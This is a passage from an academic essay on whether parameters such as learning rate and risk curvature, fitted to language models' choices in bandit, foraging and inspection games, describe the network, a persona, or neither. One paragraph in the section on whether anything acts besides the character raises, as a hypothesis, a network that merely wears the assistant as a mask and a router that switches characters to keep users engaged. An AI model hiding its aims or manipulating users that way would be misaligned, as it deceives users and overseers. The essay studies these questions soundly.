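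The problem is worse for the inverse temperature, β. The prompt so far might be compatible with many players, each completely consistent, of whom 60% would pick machine A and 40% machine B. If the network's probabilities reflect this mixture, it picks A 60% of the time. With estimated values that differ by 0.2, the softmax rule turns this into a β of about 2. That value suggests a rather erratic player, but it comes from disagreement among consistent ones. If the sampling temperature were 0, the program would pick A every time, and β would rise to its limit because of that setting.

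Okada and colleagues report that the learning rate averaged 0.71 (standard deviation 0.29) across runs of Llama with no persona and 0.53 (standard deviation 0.34) among people. A parameter for how far the player generalizes from what it has learned also varied nearly as much between runs as between people, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.38. Only θ varied clearly less between runs, at 0.19 against 0.33. If every run features the same default assistant, it is odd that its learning rate varies almost as much as that of a group of different people. Noise in the fitting could explain this, and so could a superposition of assistants that learn at different speeds. The averages and standard deviations alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

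A character can still support rougher claims. The prompt establishes that the bold forager takes more risks than the cautious one, and it probably rules out a θ of 0.3. The remaining precision in "1.40" has to come from something else, such as how the network tends to fill gaps in the prompt, the details of the task, or the equations.

### Whether anything acts besides the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains, even for the default assistant. At one end of the range they consider, the network has no aims of its own and runs the assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other end, it is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the assistant as a mask and could take the mask off. In between, training might produce a router, a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example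 to keep a user engaged. There might also be an intermediate character who plays the assistant, or an implicit author who steers the story.

A fit would recover something different under each possibility. In the operating-system view, a stable θ can describe the assistant alone. If a router changed characters after a run of losses, a single θ fitted to the whole game would average over several characters, and the tendency to switch would not belong to any of them. An implicit author could make a gambler reckless because he has to lose everything for the plot to work.

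Marks and colleagues give two reasons the character might explain most of what an assistant does. Later training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and reusing a ready-made character is an easy way for a network to fit the training examples. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more of this training, but are less sure how the second will be affected. They did not have the impression that the theory became less useful during 2025, but they consider the existing observations inconclusive.

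They ask where an assistant's goals come from, and a learning rate isn't a goal. They also accept that a network may aim at a human-like character but be limited in how well it can simulate one. This suggests that some parameters may describe the character better than others. Risk curvature (θ) is close to what a writer would mean by calling someone bold, so a character can plausibly have one. A learning rate (α) depends partly on temperament, because a stubborn character should change its mind slowly, and partly on how well the network can process 96 lines of past results. If a network told to play a quick learner and then a slow one produced nearly the same α both times, while θ still changed with the persona, the learning rate would be hard to attribute to the character.

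## The view that the parameters describe neither

A fitted parameter can predict choices well without describing either the network or a character. This view comes in three versions. In the summary version, the parameter only summarises a record of choices. In the conversation version, it describes one running conversation, made up of the weights, the prompt and the history of the game, but none of these alone. In the interpretation version, a model has a certain parameter value if the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns it that value. Philosophers developed the ideas behind the last two versions for beliefs and desires, so applying them to a learning rate is an extension, as it was for the simulator view.

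### A summary of the choices

In the summary version of this view, a fitted parameter is like an average. A town can have an average household of 2.3 people although no household contains 2.3 people, and the average is still accurate and useful to a water company for planning. Similarly, a researcher can use a θ of 1.40 for Llama's foraging to predict roughly how the next choices will go if nothing changes, and nothing needs to have a risk curvature of 1.40 for the prediction to work.

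A computer will usually find a best-fitting θ for a series of choices, just as it will find a best-fitting straight line for points that lie on a curve. Getting an estimate is therefore no evidence that anything has the property θ is supposed to measure, so the summary version is a sensible default.

One such reason would be successful prediction under new conditions. If the θ from the foraging game also predicted how Llama chooses between lotteries under the same prompt, a defender of the summary version would have to call this luck. A summary of choices in one task isn't much of a guide to choices in another, just as the average household in one town isn't much of a guide to households in the next.

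### The running conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers: the model, an instance of it on particular hardware, a virtual instance, and a thread. In the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers favours virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes a thread as a sequence of hardware instances, each passing the earlier conversation to the next. Chalmers compares this to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Several computers around the world maintain the cart, but a shopper can put things in it and find them there later, so it seems wrong to say the cart isn't real.

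Bandit tasks fit this description quite well. Different computers may have processed Claude's 96 casino visits, which were linked only by the list of past results. If a single player made all 96 choices, the thread is a good candidate for that player.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that chatbots create the illusion of a lasting conversation partner. He imagines a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every visit. The doctors pass on detailed notes, but the notes don't turn them into one doctor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that this comparison leaves out the weights. To match a language model, each new doctor would need the same brain and the same entire history of experience as the last one, which makes it much less obvious that the patient is seeing someone new. A learning rate doesn't depend on whether an interlocutor persists from one call to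 the next. It requires only that one rule connects each choice to earlier outcomes, and the same weights applied to a growing list of those outcomes could supply such a rule.

The conversation version does affect how researchers should count participants. Treating 50 runs of Claude 1.3 as 50 participants is odd if the parameters describe the network, but correct if each run has its own parameters. Llama can also have a θ of 0.65 and a θ of 1.40 without contradiction, because these belong to different conversations. A commenter whom the blogger pauldfr addresses as Simon makes a similar point about beliefs. He suspects that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs and desires to attribute to the whole model, when each conversation has its own agent.

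The conversation is harder to separate from the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends what it calls realism about characters, the view that it may be useful to treat a character as having beliefs and desires that persist through a conversation. When a conversation has only one character, a realist about characters and someone who attributes θ to the thread will usually attribute it to the same text. They would disagree if an experimenter had one chat model play two gamblers, one timid and one bold, who took turns at the same machines, because there would be one thread but two characters. If a separate θ for each gambler predicted the choices much better than a single shared θ, it would be more natural to attribute θ to the characters than to the thread.

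A more serious weakness is that if θ belongs only to a finished conversation, it gives no reason to expect the same θ in the next one. Researchers who rerun a prompt do expect the same θ, because the weights and the prompt haven't changed. But predicting θ from the weights and the prompt is what the function f(p) does in the network view. The two sides then agree about what the model will do, and disagree mainly about whether to say that θ belongs to the weights or to the conversation.

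### The best interpretation of the behaviour

Interpretivism is the theory that to have a belief is to behave in ways that make sense if one has it. On this view, a woman who packs an umbrella, cancels her picnic and brings in the washing believes that it will rain, and nobody has to find the belief in her brain to establish this. Chalmers uses this definition for what he calls quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted in this way, and the term leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

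Applied to parameters, the idea is that Llama has a quasi-θ of 1.40 under the bold prompt if the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns it that value. This differs from the summary version because an interpretation has to cover everything the model does under that prompt. Suppose the bold forager described each move as the safe option and turned down every risky lottery a researcher offered it. The 1.40 would still summarise its foraging well, but it would poorly describe the forager's attitude to risk, and an interpreter would look for another explanation of the foraging.

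Someone might object that language models are too erratic to interpret at all. Chalmers thinks a model can be interpreted if it has a core of consistent behaviour, even if it lacks quasi-beliefs in the areas where it is inconsistent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and answer only tentatively. They also examine the model's internal representations, which a strict interpretivist wouldn't need to do.

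Interpretation sets a condition for attributing θ but doesn't settle what θ belongs to, because a researcher still has to decide whose behaviour to interpret. Chalmers applies it to threads. Someone else could interpret the network's behaviour across all prompts, and would probably conclude that the network has no single θ.

Parameter values are also harder to attribute than beliefs. An observer can usually tell whether someone expects rain, but may be unable to tell from behaviour whether a learning rate is 0.1 or 0.2. If both values made equally good sense of everything a model would ever do, an interpretivist should say that there is no fact about which one it has. More often, two values make equally good sense of the choices a researcher has recorded, and recording more could show which value fits better.

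### Different parameters, almost the same choices

Two players each choose between two machines and start with an estimate of 0.5 for both. One player has α = 0.2 and β = 5, and the other has α = 0.1 and β = 10. Each tries a machine and wins 1, which raises the estimate for that machine to 0.60 for the first player and 0.55 for the second. The softmax rule multiplies the difference between the two estimates by β, which gives 0.5 for both players (5 × 0.10 and 10 × 0.05). Both will therefore choose the winning machine again with a probability of 0.62, even though the first seems to have learned twice as much.

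After a second win, the estimates are 0.68 and 0.595, and the probabilities are 0.71 and 0.72. These probabilities are so close that a researcher would need roughly 9,000 choices in exactly this position before the data could be expected to favour the true pair of values by ten to one.

The formula shows where the trouble comes from. After n wins in a row on one machine, β times the difference in value is

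β × 0.5 × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

For n = 1, this is 0.5 × α × β, which depends only on the product of the two parameters. As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks faster for the player with the higher learning rate, and the two players' probabilities gradually diverge. After ten wins they are 0.90 and 0.96. Long winning streaks therefore make the players easier to tell apart, but such streaks are rare on a machine that pays half the time.

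Suppose a researcher gives a model two personas and fits a learning rate of α = 0.2 with the first and α = 0.1 with the second. If β doubled at the same time, the model's choices may hardly have changed. The researcher could then report that the second persona halved the learning rate when there may be no difference between the personas to explain.

### Recovery and simulation

Researchers test for this problem with a procedure called parameter recovery. They choose values, say α = 0.2 and β = 5, and write a program that plays the task according to the equations with those values. They then fit the equations to the program's choices and check how close the estimates are to the values they chose. By repeating this for many pairs of values, they can see whether the task and the number of trials are sufficient to distinguish one pair from another.

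The simulated players need to resemble the real ones, because an experiment may recover middling values very well and fail at the extremes, where the values fitted to language models often fall. In Li and colleagues' betting task, for example, no fit could recover the difference between Gemini's very high risk aversion and GPT-4o's, because both values lead to practically the same bets. The same goes for values at a bound, such as Wang and colleagues' β or some of the estimates in Okada and colleagues' foraging study.

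However, even perfect recovery doesn't show that a language model follows the equations, because the simulated players follow them only by design. To test this, the researcher uses the equations, with the values fitted to the language model, to simulate whole games in which each simulated choice becomes part of the history for the next. If the language model follows the equations, the simulated games should resemble the real ones in ways that matter, such as how often the player switches and how much it earns.

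This is harder than predicting one choice at a time. In an ordinary fit, the equations receive the real player's history before every prediction, so an error on one trial does not carry over to the next. If a player picks the same machine all day, equations that merely favour the previous choice will predict nearly every move. But if those equations had to generate every choice themselves, they might settle on the other machine.

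### Workers, inspectors and near-identical agents

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues ran both tests in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). Mentalization means working out what others believe or intend and using this to guide one's own choices. In their main game, the player is an employee who decides on each of 150 trials whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Working pays off if the employer inspects, and shirking pays off otherwise. The employer was played by a program that tracked the player's habits and took account of what the player would expect from it.

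The researchers compared 67 people with groups of 49 to 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Each agent was one run of a model through the game. Each model except GPT-5, which already reasons before answering, played under two prompts. The standard prompt asked only for a choice, while the other, called Social Chain-of-Thought, had the model predict the employer's move before choosing.

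Sohail and colleagues fitted several sets of equations to each group. The simplest learner uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate they call η, and ignores the employer. A player who uses fictitious play instead keeps an estimate, P, of the probability that the employer won't inspect. Influence play adds a term for the effect of the player's own behaviour:

new P = P + η × (n − P) + κ × (w − W)

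n is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 otherwise, w is 1 if the player worked and 0 otherwise, and W is the player's guess at how likely the employer thought she was to work. A player who has just worked when the employer expected shirking will expect the employer to be less likely to inspect next time. The parameter κ sets the size of this adjustment, and when it is 0, influence play reduces to fictitious play. For comparison, the researchers included a player who never learns and works with the same probability on every trial.

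The influence play model predicted people's choices best. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 under the standard prompt, the simple reward learning model predicted best, and for Gemini no learning model predicted better than a model that never learns. The table compares how each group played with how its best-predicting model played on its own.

| Player | Winning equations | Trials worked (real / simulated) | Switches (real / simulated) |
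|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 33.6% / 35.2% | 45.5% / 47.9% |
| DeepSeek, standard prompt | Reward learning | 1.4% / 66.2% | 0.4% / 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, standard prompt | Reward learning | 4.8% / 59.1% | 4.4% / 9.1% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious play | 39.6% / 34.2% | 39.3% / 39.6% |
| Gemini, predicting first | Influence play | 23.4% / 26.1% | 22.3% / 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | 46.6% / 43.6% | 69.6% / 68.7% |
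| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34.3% / 32.4% | 53.1% / 42.6% |

DeepSeek shirked on nearly every trial under the standard prompt. The equations fitted to it describe a player who works two thirds of the time and earns about as much as a person, and DeepSeek did neither. The simulated player drifts towards working, presumably because an employer who expects shirking will inspect more often, which lowers the payoff from shirking. DeepSeek barely changed its behaviour, so its fitted η isn't the rate at which it learned from its payoffs.

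A researcher who looked only at predictions would not have guessed this. The overall score for DeepSeek's fit corresponds to an average probability of about 95% for each choice the model made, but a fit may predict this well just because the player keeps making the same choices. The equivalent figure for people is about 54%, barely better than a coin flip, yet the human fit reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and what payoffs they earned.

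Sohail and colleagues also looked at whether individuals with higher parameter values behaved differently, as they should if the parameters mean what their names suggest. People with a higher κ switched more and earned more, and people with a higher η followed the employer's last move more closely. In the language models these links were weaker and incomplete. The agents in each group were so alike that the estimated variance between them was close to zero. The researchers conclude that these results "remain interpretable only for human participants".

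That conclusion concerns the links between parameters and behaviour across individuals and shouldn't be extended to every parameter in the study. Finding such a link requires individuals who differ. Agents that share weights and a prompt should differ little when the sampling temperature is 0, as it was in every group but GPT-5's, so a defender of the network view would expect nearly identical estimates from them. The test could still work if researchers varied the prompt and checked whether prompts that raise κ also produce more switching.

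In the conversation version, the models saw only the last ten trials, a limit the researchers set to approximate human working memory and to save time and money. With a learning rate (η) of 0.1, about 35% of an estimate comes from before the last ten trials, and the models had no direct access to that information. A fitted η may therefore partly reflect how many trials the models were shown.

The other detail comes from a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors with three opponents of increasing sophistication. Each person faced all three, but each agent played only one, so the researchers combined runs against different opponents into one artificial participant. They found that this made no significant difference to the estimates, and the equations carry nothing over from one opponent to the next. Combining runs seems fine for estimating a network's parameters, but it is peculiar in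 the conversation version, because the resulting parameters belong to a participant made up of three separate conversations.

The rock-paper-scissors results also raise a worry for interpretivists. A model called ToMk won the comparison for GPT-5, but a more complex one called CHASE fitted the choices equally well before the penalty for extra parameters. Sohail and colleagues then used CHASE to infer what GPT-5 believed about its opponents, because it allowed them to compare GPT-5 with people trial by trial. That was a reasonable practical choice, but it means the reported beliefs come from one of two interpretations that fit equally well.

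### What the failures rule out

Someone who thinks the parameters describe the network or a character can reply that failed fits count only against those fits. DeepSeek's η under the standard prompt describes neither a network nor a character, because it doesn't describe DeepSeek's play. But that is no reason to reject the parameters fitted to GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, since they reproduced all three of the statistics that Sohail and colleagues checked. In rock-paper-scissors, the researchers report good to excellent recovery for the winning equations in every group, including the language models.

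I think this is right as a matter of logic, but it leaves fewer parameters to argue about. 

A fitted parameter should pass four tests before anyone asks what it describes. First, the player's choices should vary enough to keep the estimate away from the limits of its allowed range. Second, the equations should predict those choices better than a model that assumes no learning. Third, fitting the equations to simulated players with similar parameter values, in a game of the same length, should recover those values. Fourth, choices simulated from the fitted equations should show the same patterns as the player's. Parameters fitted to people have to pass the same tests, and their values also shift from one task to another.

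The GPT-4.1 results leave room for dispute even where a model fits well. When the prompt had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's move before choosing its own, influence play described its game and κ had a meaning. Under the standard prompt, the same weights produced a player who almost always shirked, and the winning equations did not contain κ. This is hard to reconcile with the function f(p), which was supposed to return a value of the same parameter for every prompt. It is also hard to reconcile with the simulator view, because the prompt assigned a procedure and did not describe anyone's temperament. A player who predicts the employer's move and then chooses in light of that prediction already does much of what fictitious play and influence play describe. The conversation version accounts for this more easily, because it counts the prompt as part of the bearer.

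The employer is a useful contrast because it was a program that ran on influence play, with η = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and β = 1.5 written into its code. If a researcher fitted its choices and got a κ of about 0.1, everyone would agree that the number described the value in the code. GPT-4.1's κ could pass all the same behavioural tests without any such quantity existing inside the network. A defender of the summary version can keep the view for this reason, but it would be harder to defend if the κ fitted against this employer also predicted how GPT-4.1 plays against a different one.

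## Fitted parameters when only the persona changes

Okada and colleagues built their foraging game to study how pairs of agents compromise. Before pairing any agents, they checked that a persona could make an agent more or less cautious. They ran Llama-3.3-70B under eight personas, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The θ values of 0.70 and 1.40 come from this check, which shows how three fitted parameters vary with the persona in a single network.

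### The foraging game

Nine locations lie in a line, with a predator at the far end, and the player picks one each round. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, location 3 is worth 9, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. If the predator attacks, the player loses 10 points instead. The prompt includes all of this but not the chance of an attack. That chance rises with the location number, and the player can learn it only from experience. Over 120 rounds, the player meets two predators, one more dangerous than the other, 60 times each.

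Every call to the model began with the persona, followed by the instructions, a table of all earlier rounds and the question of where to forage. The model named a location without writing any reasoning. Each persona had 50 "agents", which were separate runs through the game at a sampling temperature of 1.

The fitted equations describe a player who estimates, for each predator, the probability V(x) that location x is safe. At the start, V falls in equal steps from 1 at location 1 to 0.11 at location 9. After each visit, the estimate for the chosen location changes by

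(α / √t) × (outcome − V)

where the outcome is 1 for a safe visit and 0 for an attack, and t counts the player's encounters with this predator. The steps shrink as the game goes on, so this α isn't comparable with the constant learning rates from the bandit studies. A further parameter, γ, sets how far learning spreads to nearby locations. With γ = 0.7, an attack at location 5 changes the estimates for locations 4 and 6 by 70% as much as the estimate for location 5, and those for 3 and 7 by 49% as much.

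The value of a location combines its estimated safety with its payoff, x², and the possible loss:

Q(x) = V(x) × (x²)^θ − (1 − V(x)) × 10^θ

The researchers rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1 and turned them into choice probabilities with a softmax, fixing β at 5. When θ is 1, Q is the average payoff the player expects. With the starting estimates, the location with the highest value is 2 when θ is 0.33, 5 when θ is 0.70, 6 when θ is 1, and 7 when θ is 1.40.

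### Eight personas, one network

Most of the personas state an attitude to risk and then an intention for risky choices. None mentions foraging, predators or learning. The table paraphrases the personas and gives their average fitted values, along with the values for 100 agents with no persona and for 764 people who played the same game.

| Persona | θ | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe, sure option | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
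| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean towards the safer option | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The best choice has the highest average payoff; weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward justifies it; be bold only when it pays on balance | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
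| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile; go for the bold option | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| No persona | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The values of θ are precise, with 95% intervals extending at most 0.08 either side of the average. They also held up in the main experiment, where Okada and colleagues gave three of the personas to 800 new agents and fitted each agent's solo and joint choices together, using equations with an extra term for the partner. When both members of a pair had the persona with a θ of 1.40, the average was again 1.40. Pairs that combined the 0.33 and 0.70 personas averaged 0.52, about halfway between the two. So the same words reliably produce the same θ in this game, as the function f(p) requires, but it is less clear that anyone could guess θ from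 the words.

### The persona's share of the variation

Agents with the same persona also differ from one another, and we can use the published intervals to calculate how much of the variation in θ lies between personas. With 50 agents, a 95% interval extends about 2.01 standard errors either side of the mean, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √50. The interval for the 1.40 persona runs from 1.338 to 1.451, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.20 among its agents.

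Two personas produced a θ of exactly 0 for every agent and need separate treatment. For the other six, the average variance within a persona is 0.039. The variance of the six means is 0.255, or 0.254 after subtracting what sampling noise would contribute. The persona's share is therefore

0.254 / (0.254 + 0.039) ≈ 0.87

A simpler method, which divides the sum of squares between personas by the total, gives 0.85. By the same method, the persona's share is about 0.7 for α and 0.45 for γ.

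The 0.87 for Llama depends heavily on which personas the researchers wrote, so it is not a general measure of how much personas control the model's risk-taking. The simpler method gives 0.92 with all eight personas, but it would give 0.03 with only the three bold ones and 0.09 with only the fourth and fifth in the table, where θ is 0.57 and 0.70. The agents would have behaved identically in each case. A researcher can get a high share by writing personas that are far apart.

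The fit's upper limit of 1.5 on θ also affects the share. The three bold personas are all close to that limit, so they may differ from one another by more than the fit could show. In the main experiment, 29% of the agents had a fitted θ of exactly 1.5.

Even an undistorted share of 0.87 wouldn't favour the view that θ describes the character over the view that it describes the network, since θ can change with the persona under both. The experiment also used only one network, so the variation between personas can't be compared with variation between networks.

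### The persona that should have maximised its payoff

The persona with a fitted θ of 0.33 believes that the best choice has the highest average payoff, and intends to weigh gains and losses evenly "rather than lean bold or cautious". A player who does this has a θ of 1 in these equations. Okada and colleagues later used the persona as their risk-averse profile, so they named it after its fitted value rather than its text.

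The agents' scores also support the direction of this result, so it isn't an artifact of the estimator. In the main experiment, agents told to seek the highest average payoff earned 7.70 points per round over the last 60 solo rounds, compared with 12.09 for the persona that weighed risk and safety equally and 14.68 for the bold persona. These scores show that the average-payoff agents foraged too cautiously. The exact value of 0.33 is less secure because it assumes that every player begins with the same estimates of safety, and Llama may have started from different ones.

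On the simulator view, the text might suggest a careful, calculating person, and such people tend to be prudent in books and articles. But the persona expressly rules out leaning towards caution. A defender could say that the network is simulating someone who wants the highest average payoff but misjudges where to find it. In that case, 0.33 measures how well the network can portray a competent forager and is weak evidence of how much risk the character will accept.

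The words of the persona must have made a difference, because the same network got a θ of 0.65 on an equally difficult task with no persona. A failure of competence may also be part of the explanation, since finding the best location would have required Llama to average the payoffs of nine locations over as many as 119 rows of history, with no room to write anything down.

The network may have responded to "weigh the gain and the loss evenly" by favouring locations where the gain and the loss are about equal. Location 3 gives 9 points, an attack takes away 10, and this persona's average location was 3.11. This could be a coincidence, especially since that average covers two predators and the agents went further out when facing the milder one. Raising the loss to 36 points would be an easy test. A player who matches gains to losses would then move out to location 6, while almost anyone trying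 to earn points would become more careful.

The next persona in the table also describes something close to payoff maximisation, and its θ was 0.57, so the average-payoff persona isn't an isolated case. Most people who read these two personas would have predicted values near 1. This is awkward for the dispositional form of the network view, which requires f(p) to be predictable.

### Learning rates that moved without a mention of learning

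The learning rate α is about 0.9 for the three personas that leave the choice open, and 0.45, 0.39 and 0.12 for the three that favour the bold option. This seems at first to support the simulator view, because a trait that the prompt doesn't mention has changed along with one that it does. A confident risk-taker might well carry on after an attack that would make a more careful person change course.

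The learning rates of the three bold personas fit this explanation badly. If confidence made the character ignore attacks, the persona that doesn't express confidence should learn fastest. That persona says only that moderate risks are generally worthwhile, and its learning rate is 0.39. The other two express confidence. One feels able to handle risk-taking and has a learning rate of 0.45, while the other is confident that it can handle risky situations and has a learning rate of 0.12.

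The learning rate more closely follows how firmly the persona specifies what to do. The persona with an α of 0.12 intends to "go for the bold, high-reward option rather than play it safe", while the two with a middling α only lean towards the bolder option. The personas with the highest learning rates describe weighing things up, which the player can do only by consulting the history. On this reading, α describes how the network responds to a prompt, specifically how much weight it gives the persona relative to the table of past rounds. This explanation doesn't require a character who is temperamentally slow to learn.

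The estimator may contribute too. Learning affects the fit only if choices change after attacks, and an agent who favours high payoffs strongly enough will stay far out over a wide range of estimates. Values of θ near the ceiling make this worse, since a low α may then account for persistence that a higher θ would otherwise have explained. As α approaches 0, γ also loses its meaning, because hardly any learning is left to spread. The γ of 0.00 for the boldest persona therefore doesn't show that this player treats each location as unrelated to its neighbours.

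Okada and colleagues tried two other ways of writing personas, with ten agents at each of five levels. One named the disposition directly, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and the other used general statements about personality in the style of the Big Five, the standard five-trait model. They rejected the Big Five personas partly because these also shifted α and γ. But the learning rate, α, shifted under all three kinds of persona, so the effect is not peculiar to one wording. From its lowest to its highest level, α varied by 0.41 with the Big Five personas, 0.63 with the kind they chose and 0.75 with the direct descriptions.

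Even the most neutral persona, which tells the player to weigh risk and safety equally with no strong intention either way, changed some of the fitted parameters. Its θ of 0.70 is close to the 0.65 found without a persona, but α rose from 0.71 to 0.89 and γ from 0.46 to 0.71. If the default assistant has a way of learning, this persona was enough to alter it.

### Two personas that never left the first location

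Under the two most cautious personas, all 100 agents chose location 1 in all 120 rounds, and the fit returned 0 for all three parameters. The zeros for α and γ have no meaning here, but the zero for θ can be roughly interpreted, because a θ of 0 makes every payoff count the same, so that only safety matters.

The starting estimate for location 1 is 1, meaning certainly safe. After a safe visit the outcome is also 1, so the prediction error is 0 and no estimate changes, whatever the values of α and γ. If the predator never struck at location 1, a learning rate of 0.9 would therefore fit the choices exactly as well as a learning rate of 0. The learning rate would not be identifiable, and a search that starts at 0 would return 0. If the predator did strike there occasionally, the record would contain a little information, but only about agents ignoring rare attacks at the safest location.

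The fit also fails to reproduce the behaviour. With θ at 0 and β fixed at 5, the softmax gives location 1 a probability of about 0.47, so a simulated player with the fitted values would choose other locations more than half the time. No permitted value of θ does better. The estimate is at its limit because the equations can't produce a player this rigid.

The behaviour is strange for a simulated character. One of the two personas only describes a player who would "lean toward the safer option". People in the same game chose location 4.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.36, so a player who never leaves location 1 is nearly three standard deviations more cautious than the average person. The instructions also asked every agent to earn as many points as it could, and location 1 gives only one. A timid person would probably try location 2 at least once. The opposite instruction, to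 lean towards the bolder option, produced an average location of about 7 rather than a fixed choice of 9.

The network seems more likely to have treated the words "safer option" as identifying a particular answer. Location 1 is the only clearly safe location on the line, whereas several high locations fit the bold persona. Okada and colleagues call these two personas "inert" and dropped them. Dropping them was sensible for their purpose, but "inert" is an odd word for personas that changed the choices more than almost any other.

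### Weaker effects in other models

Changing the persona doesn't always shift fitted parameters as much as it shifted Llama's θ. In an early example, *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo offered GPT-4 gambles along with lists of sure amounts and had it accept or reject each amount. They used the point where it switched to estimate what each gamble was worth to it, then fitted prospect theory to the results. When asked to play a teenager or a senior citizen, GPT-4 became less loss averse, though only slightly as the senior, and its risk aversion didn't change.

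The task may be one reason, because the sample prompt states the expected value of the gamble, so a player of any age can accept amounts above that figure and reject those below it. The change in loss aversion is also open to doubt. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) suggests that the earlier study lacked mixed gambles, those with both gains and losses, which are needed to estimate loss aversion. Ross and colleagues say they did use mixed gambles, so the point remains unsettled.

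GPT-4 also gave different answers when advising people of these ages than when playing them. Its advice to senior citizens was less loss averse than its advice to teenagers or the middle-aged. The ages were the same in both cases, so an association between age words and cautious numbers can't be the whole explanation. The result depends on who is supposed to be choosing, which modestly supports the simulator view.

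The NatWest study varied personality instead of age. Its personas consist of adjectives for one of the Big Five traits, at levels from 1 to 9. The published example, for low conscientiousness, includes "very messy", "very lazy" and "very careless". GPT-4o named the smallest amount it would accept in place of each gamble, and the researchers fitted prospect theory to those amounts. With no persona, the model was close to risk-neutral. Higher openness to experience went with a higher exponent on gains (r = 0.63), which means more willingness to take risks. The researchers say that more open people are also more willing to take risks.

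The other traits followed the human pattern less well. The same researchers cite studies in which neurotic and agreeable people take fewer risks, but in GPT-4o neither trait had a detectable relation to the exponent on gains (0.01 and 0.04). Extraversion had a weak relation to it (0.28). None of the personas, even those most open to experience, made the model risk-seeking for gains in absolute terms.

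*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* provides the most useful evidence about what the parameters describe, because it applied the openness personas to a second model. Each extra level of openness raised the exponent on gains by 0.039 in GPT-4o and lowered it by 0.096 in GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo moved in much the same direction as people do within the low levels and within the high levels, but this pattern did not hold between the two groups, where the adjectives change from words such as "socially conservative" to their opposites. If the fitted value belonged to a character that the text fully determines, it could not move in opposite directions in two networks. Even if the two networks simulated different characters, the fitted value depends on the network as much as on the description.

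*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary experimental participant as its persona. Players brew potions from ingredients and choose which of six potions to attempt next. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model, then repeated the runs with a persona describing a university student who is taking part for course credit and wants to do well. They counted choices and fitted no cognitive model, so the results do not depend on a parameter estimator.

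The student persona hardly affected GPT-5, which repeated its previous goal 93% of the time without the persona and 95% with it. Qwen3 32B stayed at 94%. The students in the original study repeated theirs 54% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to that without the persona, at 53%, but dropped to 33% when told to be one of the students. It also worked through all six potions in a fixed order more often, completing about ten such cycles per game with the persona, compared with 1.6 without it and an average of two for people.

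Where the persona had an effect, it made the model play less like the people it described. This is evidence against the idea that a persona reliably produces a character with those people's habits. The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker, because being a student implies little about potions and the default assistant may already have been acting as a participant. For Gemini, Molinaro and colleagues found that a prompt to reason step by step lowered repetition about as much as the persona did, to 30%. In the persona prompt, the words about doing one's best may have mattered more than the student role.

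### Why questionnaires give a cleaner answer

On questionnaires, the persona appears to account for almost all the variation in scores. In *Stable Personas*, the study of simulated ADHD symptoms, the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores and the model explained 0.3%. Like the 0.87 for θ, these percentages depend on which personas the researchers chose. Characters with low, moderate and high symptoms averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 on a 36-point scale, and differences this large leave only a small share of the variance to other factors.

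The 0.3% also leaves out differences between networks that depend on the persona, which matter most here. The statistical model gives each language model a single adjustment that applies to every persona. If one network scores higher than another on moderate symptoms but lower on severe ones, most of that difference goes into the unexplained variance. The networks' order did change somewhat between personas. With the moderate persona, average scores ranged from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for GPT OSS, while with the high one, Llama had the lowest average and Gemini the highest. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are an extreme case because they responded to openness in opposite directions. An analysis of this form could average out their responses and find hardly any effect of the model.

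The questionnaire was also easy to answer in character because it covers ADHD symptoms and the researchers wrote their personas from diagnostic criteria for ADHD. A model can therefore answer much of it from the persona.

The same study also tested answers further from the description by having each model write about a working day. Other language models rated the symptoms in the text without seeing the persona. Over a conversation of 18 turns, self-reports for the high-symptom persona stayed almost unchanged, while ratings of the writing fell by 3.5 points (5.5 for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude). With no persona, the models gave themselves an average score of 14.7, but raters gave their writing 2.2. A model's self-report for a character can therefore differ from what it writes as that character, and a parameter fitted to 120 choices is closer to the writing than to the self-report.

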